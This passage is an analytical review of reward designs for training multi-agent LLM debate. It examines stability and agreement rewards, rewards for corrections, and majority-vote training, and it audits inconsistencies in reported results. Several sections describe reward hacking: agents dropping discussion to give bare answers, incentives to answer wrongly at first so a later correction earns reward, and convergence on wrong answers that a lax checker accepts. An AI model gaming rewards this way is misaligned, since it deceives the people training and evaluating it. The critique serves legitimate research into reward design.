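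Training tends to push models toward wrong answers that the checker consistently accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports small GRPO runs, of 320 responses each, with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. During training, the share of responses it accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions went the same way. A group of agents trained with such a checker could settle on stable, unanimous answers and earn high rewards, even though those answers were almost never right.

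A designer who uses the conditional reward can either exclude unlabeled questions from training, which reduces the training data, or reward stability and agreement on them unconditionally. The second option gives a group that is wrong throughout the same reward as one that is right throughout.

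## Results of training on stability and agreement with known answers

Tang and colleagues tested UDPO on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA, and included the task reward throughout. They used five open models: Llama-4, Qwen-3, Gemma-3n, Mixtral and Phi-4. In the main experiment, five agents from different model families debated for five rounds after giving their first answers.

The experiments compared UDPO with untrained debate and with two older multi-agent training methods, adapted to debate for the comparison. MAPPO trains agents with a shared critic, a component that estimates the expected reward using information from the whole group. RMAAC trains agents to cope with worst-case distortions of what they observe. The table gives the accuracy of the group's final vote, in per cent.

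| Test | Untrained | MAPPO | RMAAC | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 92.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.8 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.4 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

Uncertainty also fell. On GSM8K, the uncertainty score for answer changes dropped from 0.228 to 0.065, for disagreement from 0.172 to 0.038, and for the final vote from 0.285 to 0.058. Tang and colleagues also varied the number of agents and rounds and tried groups of five copies of one model. UDPO beat untrained debate by at least 14 points in every case.

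The comparison with MAPPO is hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues write that they set MAPPO to optimise for consensus, but don't say whether its reward used the known answers. If it didn't, part of UDPO's 19-point lead on GSM8K comes from UDPO's access to those answers.

### Why lower uncertainty proves little

UDPO rewards agents for lowering these uncertainty scores, so the drop mainly shows that training achieved its objective. The scores also give some evidence of where the gain in accuracy came from, because $U_{\text{inter}}$ averages the disagreement over six rounds of answers, including the first. Its value of 0.038 on GSM8K means that at most $6 \times 0.038$, or 23%, of the pairs of trained agents disagreed in their first answers. The limit is 29% on TruthfulQA and 19% on CommonsenseQA.

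Most pairs therefore agreed before any agent had read another's answer. The trained agents also rarely changed their answers later, so much of the improvement probably comes from what each agent answers alone. The accuracy of the first answers, or of a vote without debate, would help check this, but Tang and colleagues report results only for the final vote.

Work by Qiao and colleagues suggests that some of the disagreement lost in training may have been useful. They split the uncertainty of a group into two parts. Let $p_i$ be the probabilities with which agent $i$ gives each possible answer, $\bar{p}$ the average of these over the group, and $H$ the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Then

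$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic part measures how much the agents differ from one another, and the aleatoric part measures how much each agent's own answers vary by chance. If one agent always answers A and another always answers B, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it epistemic. If both agents choose between A and B by tossing a coin, the total is also one bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

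Qiao and colleagues found that debate among untrained models worked best when epistemic uncertainty was high at the start and aleatoric uncertainty stayed under control. The agreement reward penalises both kinds. It makes sense to train agents that answer at random to be less random, but agents that firmly disagree may have something to learn from each other. Accuracy can also rise without uncertainty falling. When two copies of Qwen2.5-3B debated, both their accuracy and the entropy of their word choices rose.

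The averages also don't show how often the trained agents agreed on a wrong answer. A divided vote contributes more than 1/3 to $U_{\text{sys}}$, so an average of 0.058 on GSM8K means that at least 82% of the trained debates ended unanimously. The group was wrong on 7.7% of the questions, and the published averages are consistent with any share of those failures being unanimous, from none to all. Before training, at most a third of the failures were unanimous. Anyone who treats unanimity as a sign that an answer is right needs to know whether that share rose, but Tang and colleagues do not separate the trained groups' unanimous errors from their divided ones.

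### Removing one reward at a time

In their ablation experiments, Tang and colleagues retrained the five-agent group without one of the three uncertainty-based rewards. Each time, accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with full UDPO.

| Reward left out | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −5.8 | −5.5 | −5.7 |
| Agreement | −4.1 | −3.3 | −4.3 |
| Final decision | −7.5 | −7.2 | −7.9 |

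Leaving out any one of the uncertainty-based rewards lowered accuracy on all three tests, and the sizes of the drops ranked in the same order each time. This is the paper's best evidence that these rewards help accuracy when combined with a task reward. Leaving one out gives the task reward a larger share of the total, so accuracy should have risen if the uncertainty-based rewards mainly competed with correctness.

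The weakest of these reduced versions still beat untrained debate by 16.4 points on GSM8K, 9.7 on TruthfulQA and 8.2 on CommonsenseQA. Because every version kept the task reward, the ablation can't show whether rewarding stability and agreement alone would raise or lower accuracy. Tang and colleagues also ran no version with only the task reward under the same optimiser, so their results don't separate the effect of the new rewards from that of ordinary training on known answers.

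Adding up the losses from the ablations doesn't reliably fill this gap. If the three losses were additive, a group trained on the task reward alone would score 74.9% on GSM8K, 72.7% on TruthfulQA and 73.6% on CommonsenseQA. The last figure is below the untrained group's 75.4%, and it would be strange if ten passes through questions with known answers had made the agents worse. More likely, the rewards depend on one another, so that leaving out one also removes some of the benefit of the others. Leaving out all three would then lower the scores by less than the sum of the losses, and the task reward alone could account for much more of the gain than these figures suggest.

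Another useful control would be to train each model alone on the same questions and only then let the models debate. Qiao and colleagues did this for their method and scored each agent's responses without a final vote, so voting could not account for any improvement. They report that debate training improved the models' independent reasoning more than training each model alone did.

It is also unclear how much of the ablation result is noise, because Tang and colleagues don't report error bars, the number of repeated training runs or test-set sizes. The stability reward's 5.8-point difference on GSM8K would be well outside the margin of error on the full test set of 1,319 questions, but a difference of about 6 points could arise by chance on a sample of 200. This margin covers only the choice of questions, and results could also vary between training runs with different random seeds.

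### Debates with compromised agents

A reward for stability might protect a group against a member that argues persuasively for false answers. Tang and colleagues tested this by altering one, two or three of the five agents to introduce subtle errors into plausible arguments. Every method lost accuracy as more agents were altered, but the UDPO group remained the most accurate in all nine combinations of test and number of altered agents.

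The UDPO group also started from a much higher level, so its lead doesn't by itself mean that it resisted the errors better. On GSM8K, one compromised agent lowered the UDPO group's score by 12.7 points, compared with 13.5 for the untrained group, 10.9 for MAPPO and 10.4 for RMAAC, so UDPO was no more robust there than the other training methods. On TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA, however, it lost about 6 points while the others lost at least 10, which is better evidence that UDPO protects against a compromised agent.

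When three of the five agents were compromised, the UDPO group's vote was still right on 56% to 74% of the questions. On those questions, some compromised agents must have voted for the right answer, or their votes must have split among different wrong ones. The attack was therefore much weaker than three agents all arguing for the same wrong answer, which is the harder case for a group trained to agree.

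### Figures that do not fit together

The untrained groups of five copies of one model did even worse on GSM8K than the mixed group, scoring between 58.2% (Gemma-3n) and 65.8% (Qwen-3). Du and colleagues' ChatGPT agents had reached 85.0% in 2023. Choi and colleagues got 94.0% from a simple vote, which is higher than even the 92.3% that Tang and colleagues report after training. Different samples and prompts alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

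If the scoring program could not read many of the untrained agents' answers, that could explain both the low initial accuracy and the large gain. Training with a task reward would quickly teach the agents to give readable answers, and accuracy would rise while every uncertainty score fell. The results show this pattern, but improved reasoning would also produce it. Comparing the share of unreadable answers before and after training would help distinguish the two explanations.

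The gains by difficulty don't match the overall gains either. Tang and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels according to how uncertain the untrained group's final vote was. Averaged over tests and models, UDPO's gain rose steadily from 2.1 points at the lowest level to 18.3 at the highest. But the five-agent group's overall gain, averaged over the three tests, was 19.0 points, which is larger than the average gain at any level. This is possible only if questions and gains were spread very unevenly across the tests.

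The mismatch is larger on GSM8K. At least 73% of the successful untrained debates ended unanimously, so at least half of all questions belong in the lowest level. If those questions gained 2.1 points, the rest must have gained about 46 points on average to produce the reported overall gain of 23.9. MAPPO and RMAAC gained most at medium difficulty, and Tang and colleagues take this contrast with UDPO as a sign that UDPO deals with the real causes of failure on hard questions. The figures by difficulty would have to be consistent with the main results to support that conclusion.

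In the experiments with groups of copies, UDPO raised Qwen-3's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.8% to 90.2%. A separate table gives Qwen's accuracy under attack and the size of the drop, so its accuracy without an attack can be calculated.

| Qwen, no attack | Untrained | UDPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reported directly | 65.8 | 90.2 | 24.4 |
| GSM8K, implied by the attack results | 69.8 | 82.4 | 12.6 |
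| TruthfulQA, reported directly | 69.5 | 88.2 | 18.7 |
| TruthfulQA, implied by the attack results | 72.5 | 81.2 | 8.7 |

The implied gains are about half the reported ones. The two experiments may have used different versions of Qwen or different groups, but the descriptions don't explain the difference.

Even the correlations that motivated the rewards vary within the paper. In a chart for CommonsenseQA, the correlations with accuracy are −0.28 for changes of answer, −0.22 for disagreement and −0.37 for the final vote, less than half as strong as those in the table for Qwen. The correlation for disagreement is not statistically significant, and the significance levels in the chart imply that it is based on only about 55 debates. These weaker correlations don't support the claim in Tang and colleagues' plain-language summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that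 the signals reliably flagged when a group was about to fail.

None of these conflicts shows that the main result is false. ICML accepted the paper for 2026 as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers, and the conference version may correct or explain some of the conflicts. The February 2026 preprint names an anonymous code repository, but anyone repeating the experiment from the preprint alone would have to guess at important settings. For example, training all 109 billion parameters of Llama-4-Scout with the stated optimiser usually takes roughly 1.7 terabytes of memory. Tang and colleagues list eight GPUs, which hold at most 0.64 terabytes in total, so they presumably used a memory-saving technique that is missing from their list of training settings.

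### TruthfulQA and honesty

Of the three tests, TruthfulQA seems to measure truthfulness most directly. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published it in 2022 to measure how often language models repeat falsehoods that many people believe. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and finance. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, but a model trained on human writing may say that you will get arthritis.

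The test has two main formats. In one, the model writes its own answer, and a person or another model judges whether it is true. An answer such as "I have no comment" then counts as truthful, because it asserts nothing false. In the other, the model chooses among given answers. Tang and colleagues do not say which format they used, but it was probably multiple choice, because their rewards need a program that can tell whether two agents gave the same answer and whether it matches the known one. If so, the agents could not earn credit by admitting that they did not know, unless one of the options allowed it.

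Lin and colleagues released TruthfulQA as a test, without a separate training set. A group trained on it has therefore probably seen some of the test questions, and Tang and colleagues do not explain how they divided them. If the same questions appeared in training and testing, the agents could have memorised the answers over ten passes. Even if no questions overlapped, the agents could have learned a habit, such as avoiding the option that sounds like folk wisdom, that raises their score on this test without making them more accurate about anything else. A better check would be to train a group only on GSM8K and test it on TruthfulQA.

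A rise from 71.8% to 88.7% is evidence that the group chose correctly more often on questions of this kind. The score covers only the group's final vote, so false claims made during the debate do not lower it.

The score is an even weaker measure of honesty, because it does not take into account what an agent believes. An agent that believes cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and says so, is honest but gets no credit. If training then teaches it that the least alarming option usually earns the reward, it may choose "nothing in particular" without changing its belief. Its score would rise even though it had become less honest. To find out whether training made the agents more honest, an experimenter would need separate evidence of what they believe, such as the answers they give when no reward or peer favours a particular one.

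## Rewards for correct changes of position, and rules for stopping early

Tang and colleagues use the known answers only to check the group's final vote. A designer can also use them to check each change of answer, rewarding an agent for moving from wrong to right and penalising it for moving from right to wrong. This avoids treating a correction as a fault, but it creates a new problem because an agent must first be wrong to earn the reward.

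### What a correction is worth

*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full table of rewards for changes of answer. The researchers train a small pruning model that decides which messages each debating agent reads, and do not train the agents themselves. The agents are three commercial models (Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral-small-3.2) that answer a question over three rounds. Before each of the last two rounds, the pruning model goes through the previous responses one at a time and decides whether to add each to an agent's prompt. Its reward depends on whether that agent's answer was right before and after the decision.

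| Decision | Right, stays right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong, stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the message on | $ka$ | $-2a$ | $2a$ | $-a/(N-1)$ |
| Withhold it | $a$ | – | – | $-a/(N-1)$ |

The scale $a$ is 1 the first time the agents exchange messages and 1.5 the second time, because later answers are closer to the result. The coefficient $k$ lies between −1 and 1, and was 1 in the main experiments. The penalty for staying wrong is small enough that a late correction still leaves a positive total reward. With three agents, two decisions that leave the answer wrong subtract $a$ in total, and a third that corrects it adds $2a$.

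Working out these amounts on paper shows what they would encourage, without having to apply them to the agents. The table below does this for every agent's change or lack of change in the four example debates, with $a = k = 1$, and compares the totals with the stability reward.

| Debate | Stability reward | Total from rewarding changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong throughout | 1 | −4.5 |
| 2: the correct agent persuades | 0.667 | 9.5 |
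| 3: the correct agent gives in | 0.833 | −6 |
| 4: correct throughout | 1 | 9 |

Giving in is now the worst outcome, and persuading is the best. But debate 2 also scores higher than debate 4, so a group would earn more reward by starting with two wrong answers and correcting them than by being right from the start.

A simpler version shows where this comes from. Let $z_t$ be 1 if an agent's answer in round $t$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward of 1 for each correction and −1 for each new mistake is $z_{t+1} - z_t$, and over a whole debate it adds up to

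$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (z_{t+1} - z_t) = z_T - z_0$$

An agent that controls its first answer can raise this total by getting that answer wrong on purpose. Adding a reward of $z_0$ for the first answer removes this incentive, but the total then equals $z_T$, which rewards only the correctness of the final answer. Scoring each change is still useful because it shows the trainer in which round the answer improved or got worse.

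The problem does not affect Ye and colleagues' method, because the pruning model has no control over the first answers. Their results, in per cent correct, are:

| Method | MATH-Hard | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among three answers | 55.0 | 58.7 | 60.7 |
| Vote among more answers | 64.0 | 62.7 | 66.2 |
| Debate with every message | 65.7 | 67.5 | 63.7 |
| Debate with trained pruning | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.3 |

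MATH-Hard contains difficult competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. Ye and colleagues write that these results settle whether debate is worthwhile, but tests of 100 questions each are too small to support that claim. On MMLU-Pro, the pruned debate beats the larger vote, which cost about a fifth less, by less than a fifth of a question.

The exact amounts in the reward table also seem to matter little. In a later experiment on MATH-Hard with a newer Grok model, accuracy was 65.2% after training with the full table and 64.3% after training with plain rewards of +1 and −1. The pruning model scored 63.3% before training. Each figure varied by about three points between repetitions.

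### Training the agents to change correctly

ACC-Debate (Estornell and colleagues, 2024) is an early method for training the agents themselves. It trains one agent to answer and another to criticise, using examples from debates steered towards or away from the known answer. *MADA-RL* (Pulici and colleagues) rewards a critic for improving on the first answers. This kind of reward doesn't encourage deliberate early mistakes as long as the agents giving the first answers don't share in it.

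Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, train the agents together and reward each response for what follows it. They first train a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is right, on 7,463 GSM8K problems with known answers. If $v_t^{(i)}$ is the verifier's score for agent $i$ in round $t$, the agent's reward for that response is

$$R_t^{(i)} = \frac{1}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}} \left( v_t^{(i)} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_{t'}^{(j)} \right)$$

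The first term rewards the agent's own answer. The second rewards it for the group's later answers, with less weight on distant rounds if $\gamma$ is below 1. A response that helps another agent find a mistake therefore earns a higher reward than an equally correct one that doesn't.

Park and colleagues also add incentives for particular changes of answer. An agent that moves from wrong to right earns $\alpha_1$ if most of the others were already right and $\alpha_0$ if most of them were wrong. It loses the same amount for the opposite move. When the majority moves from wrong to right after an agent's message, that agent earns $\beta_1$ if its own answer was right and $\beta_0$ if it was wrong. It loses the same amount if the majority moves from right to wrong.

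They trained pairs of Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, and tested groups of three. In the main experiment they trained only the responses after round 0, which also removes any chance to profit from a wrong first answer. On GSM8K, the share of responses that changed from wrong to right or the reverse was:

| Agents and rounds | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, round 0 to 1 | 10.2% | 9.1% |
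| Trained, round 0 to 1 | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| Untrained, round 1 to 2 | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Trained, round 1 to 2 | 3.6% | 2.4% |

The untrained agents' accuracy rose from 67.7% to 68.8%, then fell to about 64%. The trained agents' accuracy rose from 67.7% to about 80% after one exchange and 81% after two. In the first exchange, the trained agents made six times as many corrections as new mistakes, while the untrained agents made about as many of each. But the share of responses that changed between right and wrong was only slightly lower with training, at 16.6% instead of 19.3%, so a reward for stability would hardly reflect the improvement.

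On ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose less, from 48.1% to 53.2%. Changes from right to wrong answers in the first exchange rose from 7.2% without training to 8.6% with it.

The trained models scored 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K when they saw only the question, without debate messages, and the untrained model scored 60.9%, so the training did not simply teach them more mathematics. Agents trained on ANLI also debated better on GSM8K, reaching 72.0% in the last round, eight points more than untrained agents. Imitation worked much worse, as accuracy fell by 11 points in both later rounds when Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the best tenth of 12,800 debates between untrained agents.

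The incentives for particular changes accounted for little of this. When $\alpha_1$ was raised from 0 to 2, the rate at which agents abandoned a correct answer shared by the majority fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. The rate at which they adopted the majority's answer when it was correct also fell slightly, from 22.9% to 21.9%.

Raising $\alpha_0$, the reward for correcting oneself against a wrong majority, probably had no effect. Park and colleagues report a gain of 2.57% over a baseline of 0.0661. That baseline should be the difference between two shares, but the shares differ by 0.0681, and using this figure turns the gain into a tiny loss. Raising either incentive for influencing others changed the balance it targets by at most 0.3 percentage points.

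The incentive $\beta_0$ is risky in principle because it rewards an agent for a wrong answer whenever the majority then recovers, whether or not the wrong answer helped. At $\beta_0 = 2$, this reward exceeds the verifier's maximum score of 1 for a correct response. The agents do not seem to have exploited it, since the share of cases in which it was given fell from 2.3% to 1.6%.

### Rewarding only the answer after reading

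*Learning from Self-Debate* achieves a similar result with a simpler reward. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, each earning +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The trainer picks two and presents one to the model as its own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The model then writes several new responses, which are scored the same way.

The reward does not depend on whether the model changed its position. The trainer compares each new response only with others that followed the same two solutions, so they all start from the same position. Responses that correct a wrong position or keep a right one therefore gain an advantage over those that end up wrong. A later correction adds nothing to the reward for the first answer, so the model cannot increase its reward by starting out wrong.

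The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which trained the same models on the same mathematical problems without the second step. Five copies of each model then answered four mathematics tests and debated for one round. The table gives average accuracy in per cent when the pair is the model's two most common answers, which was the better of two ways of choosing it.

| Model | DAPO, vote | DAPO, debate | Self-debate, vote | Self-debate, debate |
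|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Debate raised the two larger models' scores by 3.5 and 4.9 points after self-debate training, but barely helped or slightly hurt them after ordinary training. Extra computation does not fully explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B-Base reached 55.8% in debate after only 125 steps of self-debate training, which used fewer resources than the 200 steps of DAPO. However, two of the tests are AIME exams with 30 questions each, and results on them vary by several points.

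Agents based on Qwen3-4B-Base went from wrong to right in 9.4% of cases, up from 5.3% under DAPO, and from right to wrong in 2.2%, down from 3.3%. Overall, they switched between right and wrong answers more often than the less accurate DAPO agents, which is the clearest conflict between the stability reward and accuracy in any of these experiments.

The second step also faded out by itself, because over time, for more and more pairs, the second responses were all right or all wrong, which gave them an advantage of zero.

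### Agents that stopped debating

A reward for the right answer does not oblige an agent to take part in the discussion. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer and to use the confidence that others stated. Besides a reward for correctness, the agents received a reward based on

$$z \log w + (1-z) \log (1-w)$$

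where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If an agent is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p \log w + (1-p)\log(1-w)$, which is highest at $w = p$. The agent therefore has no reason to exaggerate its confidence or to understate it.

During training, the agents stopped discussing each other's reasoning and confidence and gave only a final answer. This was reward hacking. Both rewards depend only on an agent's own answer and confidence, so an explanation raises the reward only if writing it helps the agent find the answer. Other agents need that explanation in the next round, but training scored one response at a time, so the reward did not account for any harm to them from leaving it out.

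The fix was a bonus for words and phrases that people use in discussions, such as "agent", "I agree", "but I think", "convinced" and "skeptical". The bonus had a scale of 5, compared with 10 for correctness and 3 for confidence.

A bonus for set phrases can bring back the appearance of a discussion, but it is a poor way to get agents to examine each other's arguments again. Qiao and colleagues' example of lazy consensus, "I agree with the other agent's answer", contains two of the listed phrases, and an agent can add it to any response, right or wrong, without checking anything. The bonus also stops having an effect once every attempt contains enough of the phrases, so it cannot push agents to examine an argument rather than just mention it.

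With the same varied first answers, training with the confidence reward led to higher accuracy than training without it in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, though often by a point or less. These results support the confidence reward, but they don't settle whether real engagement returned, because the gains could come from agents weighing the others' arguments or from agents following the most confident one.

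A designer could test whether agents engage with each other's arguments by replacing a sound argument with a flawed one that reaches the same answer. This should affect an agent that examines arguments, but not one that only looks at answers and confidence scores. Park and colleagues' test without messages is weaker. It shows that their agents' gains depended on the messages, but an agent that only counted votes would also have passed.

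In *Learning from Self-Debate*, agents engaged more without a bonus for doing so, which gives some reason for optimism. A judge model rated from 0 to 2 how well agents responded to their peers and decided whether to revise. The average was 0.84 after self-debate training and 0.68 after DAPO. A score of 0.84 is still low, and the training prompt told the model to list the conflicts between the two solutions and find the errors. But the training also used problems on which the model's own answers conflicted, where comparing two solutions is more likely to help than on problems it already solves reliably.

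### Short debates without a reward for agreement

The agreement reward rewards agents both for agreeing and for doing so early. If the designer mainly wants to save computation, a program can end the debate once further rounds seem unlikely to help, without rewarding the agents for stopping.

The simplest rule is to stop as soon as all the agents agree. In the four example debates, this rule would leave every final answer unchanged and cut the number of responses from 48 to 21. The two groups that start unanimous would stop after three responses each, the group in debate 3 after six, and the group in debate 2 after nine. The agents in debate 2 would have as much time to correct their mistakes as before.

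The rule skips the debate when a group starts in agreement, even if its answer is wrong. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, it would have skipped the debate on 79% of the questions, including those that all five copies got wrong. But groups rarely leave a consensus, so a full debate would probably not have corrected most of those errors.

The stopping rule and the reward must stay separate during training. Suppose the trainer subtracts $c$ from the agents' reward for each round after the first answers, and the debate ends at unanimity. With a task reward of 1, debate 2 (a successful correction) earns $1 - 2c$ and debate 1 (an immediate wrong consensus) earns 0. If $c$ is above one half, the wrong consensus earns the higher reward. On questions that the group never answers correctly, any positive penalty favours agreeing at once, as the agreement reward does.

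Ye and colleagues varied $k$ and found that rewarding less communication can lower accuracy even when the reward depends on the agent being right. Lowering $k$ reduces the reward for passing messages to an agent whose answer is already correct. When $k$ went from 1 to 0, the pruning model passed on 9.2 messages per debate instead of 15.8, out of a possible 18. Accuracy on MATH-Hard fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while resource use fell only from 94% to 81% of that of a full debate. Training first with $k = 1$ and switching to 0 later reduced accuracy less, to 64.0%, with resource use at 89%, perhaps because the model had already learned which messages were useful.

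A stopping rule can use the agents' confidence instead of their agreement, provided that agents tend to be more confident when they are right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On hard questions, this probability rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama after the confidence training. Agreement among repeated, independent answers from the same model was a better indicator than confidence, even after training, at about 0.85 for both models.

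Agreement is a useful signal for deciding when to stop a debate, as long as agents are not under pressure to agree. If training rewarded early agreement, stopping at agreement would also cut off debates that needed more discussion. Yoa and colleagues' confidence-guided method is consistent with using agreement to stop debates but not as a reward, because it reserves debate for questions where an exchange is likely to help.

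Whether stopping early raises or lowers accuracy depends on how the agents behave in later rounds. For Park and colleagues' untrained agents on GSM8K, stopping after the first exchange would have avoided a third of the responses and raised accuracy by almost five points. For the trained agents, it would have lowered accuracy by about one point. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, accuracy on three of the four tests rose in the early rounds and then declined, even after training.

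On the fourth test, MATH500, more rounds led to more errors. In the paper's case study, the model's wrong first answers averaged 7,121 tokens and its right ones 2,227. The paper hypothesizes that long, mistaken solutions take up most of what the agents read and draw them towards the same mistake. If so, ending the debate early would avoid the text that uses the most compute and prevent some of the added errors.

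Limiting the length of each message is less promising. Ye and colleagues cut off the agents' responses in the first two rounds and left the last round complete. On MATH-Hard, debate scored 63.0% with a loose limit, at 84% of the cost of a full debate, and 53.8% with the tightest limit, at 66% of the cost. A vote among 12 independent answers scored 62.0% at 68% of the cost.

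## Training on agreement without known answers

A trainer can also replace the answer key with agreement, treating the group's final majority answer as correct and training the models towards it. Tang and colleagues always kept the task reward, so the closest evidence on training without known answers comes from methods that do this.

One of them is Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), which Samanta and colleagues present in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. A transcript in their appendix shows the risk of training on agreement. Three untrained agents were asked how far a driver can go on a full 12-gallon tank if she used 4 gallons of petrol over 100 miles. One correctly answered 300 miles, but the other two answered 48, so 48 became the majority answer. If that debate were used for training, MACA would teach the model to avoid the correct solution.

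### How MACA learns from a debate

Three copies of one model answer a question, read each other's responses and answer once more. The trainer then labels the final responses that give the majority answer as preferred and the rest as rejected. Samanta and colleagues tried four ways of training on these labeled responses.

The simplest method is imitation, which makes the preferred responses more probable and ignores the rejected ones. The second method uses a majority reward. The model writes eight new responses to the same prompt, and each earns 1 if it matches the stored majority answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the eight rewards.

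The other two methods learn from both sides of the split. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same question and lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a response under the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses the same labels but doesn't need the responses to be paired.

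A unanimous debate has no rejected response, so DPO cannot train on it, even if all three agents are wrong. The other three methods train on unanimous debates, including those in which every agent is wrong. None of the four methods rewards an agent for keeping its answer or for agreeing early.

Samanta and colleagues trained four small models on 1,500 questions from each dataset and tested them on 500 others, with three repetitions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two Llama models. "Debate" is the final majority vote, and "alone" is a single model without debate.

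| Model and test | Untrained | Imitation | Majority reward | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, MATH, debate | 32.8 | 34.1 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 59.7 |
| Llama-8B, MATH, alone | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K, debate | 74.0 | 66.3 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K, alone | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K, debate | 65.6 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
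| Llama-3B, GSM8K, alone | 57.3 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 |

The two preference methods did best for most models. Imitation lowered Llama-8B's GSM8K score by almost 16 points when the model answered alone, and the majority reward lowered Llama-3B's by about five.

The majority reward did more damage when the labels came from a vote without debate. In that experiment, Llama-3B fell from 72.8% to 50.5% on GSM8K and Llama-8B from 67.8% to 54.3%, while DPO on debates raised them to 76.5% and 86.0%. The same reward nearly doubled Qwen-2B's accuracy, from 26.4% to 50.9%. (The untrained Llama-3B scores 57.3% in one of the paper's tables and 72.8% in another, so gains are comparable only within a table.)

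### What the token limit hides

Samanta and colleagues cut off every response at 256 tokens to save computation. On MATH, 82.8% of the untrained Qwen-2B's responses reached this limit. A response that stops before its final answer counts as wrong, so a model can gain accuracy just by learning to write shorter responses. To check for this effect, they raised the limit to 512 tokens when testing models that had been trained with the 256-token limit on three mathematics datasets combined. Gains are in percentage points.

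| Model and test | Untrained, 256 tokens | Gain | Untrained, 512 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 10.4 | +12.2 | 32.8 | +15.6 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 27.0 | +27.8 | 47.4 | +24.6 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 32.0 | +21.2 | 60.8 | +6.4 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 69.6 | +10.8 | 76.8 | −0.2 |

Qwen-2B kept its gains, but Llama-3B lost most of its gain on MATH and all of its gain on GSM8K. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, enough for every response to finish, training on single datasets still helped. Qwen-2B rose from 50.8% to 75.5% on GSM8K and from 48.2% to 54.4% on MATH, and Llama-3B rose from 45.1% to 60.9% on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test.

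These results show that training on agreement did more than shorten responses. But Samanta and colleagues attribute none of Qwen-2B's 12.2-point gain on MATH to finishing more responses, which is hard to believe when doubling the length limit tripled the untrained model's accuracy. They also tested longer limits only on the two smallest models answering alone, so it is unclear how much of Llama-8B's rise from 32.8% to 59.7% in debate would remain under a longer limit.

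### Majority answers compared with true answers

The appendices compare MACA with the same training on true answers. Averaged over the four models on MATH and GSM8K, debating groups scored 62.5% after DPO on majority answers and 62.0% after DPO on true answers. With GRPO, the averages were 59.5% and 60.3%, respectively. With KTO, the average was much lower for true answers, but only because Llama-3B collapsed to 29.4% on GSM8K when trained on them, compared with 73.8% when trained on majority answers. The model lost more than half its accuracy despite training on correct labels, so the collapse was probably a technical failure.

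Wrong labels did little harm partly because the majority was usually right. Among 2,226 responses that Samanta and colleagues examined, 68.0% of majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of the rejected minority responses. Another likely reason is that much of the early gain came from giving a readable answer within the limit, which a model can learn as well from a finished solution that is wrong as from one that is right. The share of unreadable responses in Qwen-2B's debates on GSM8K fell from 13.8% to 0.6%.

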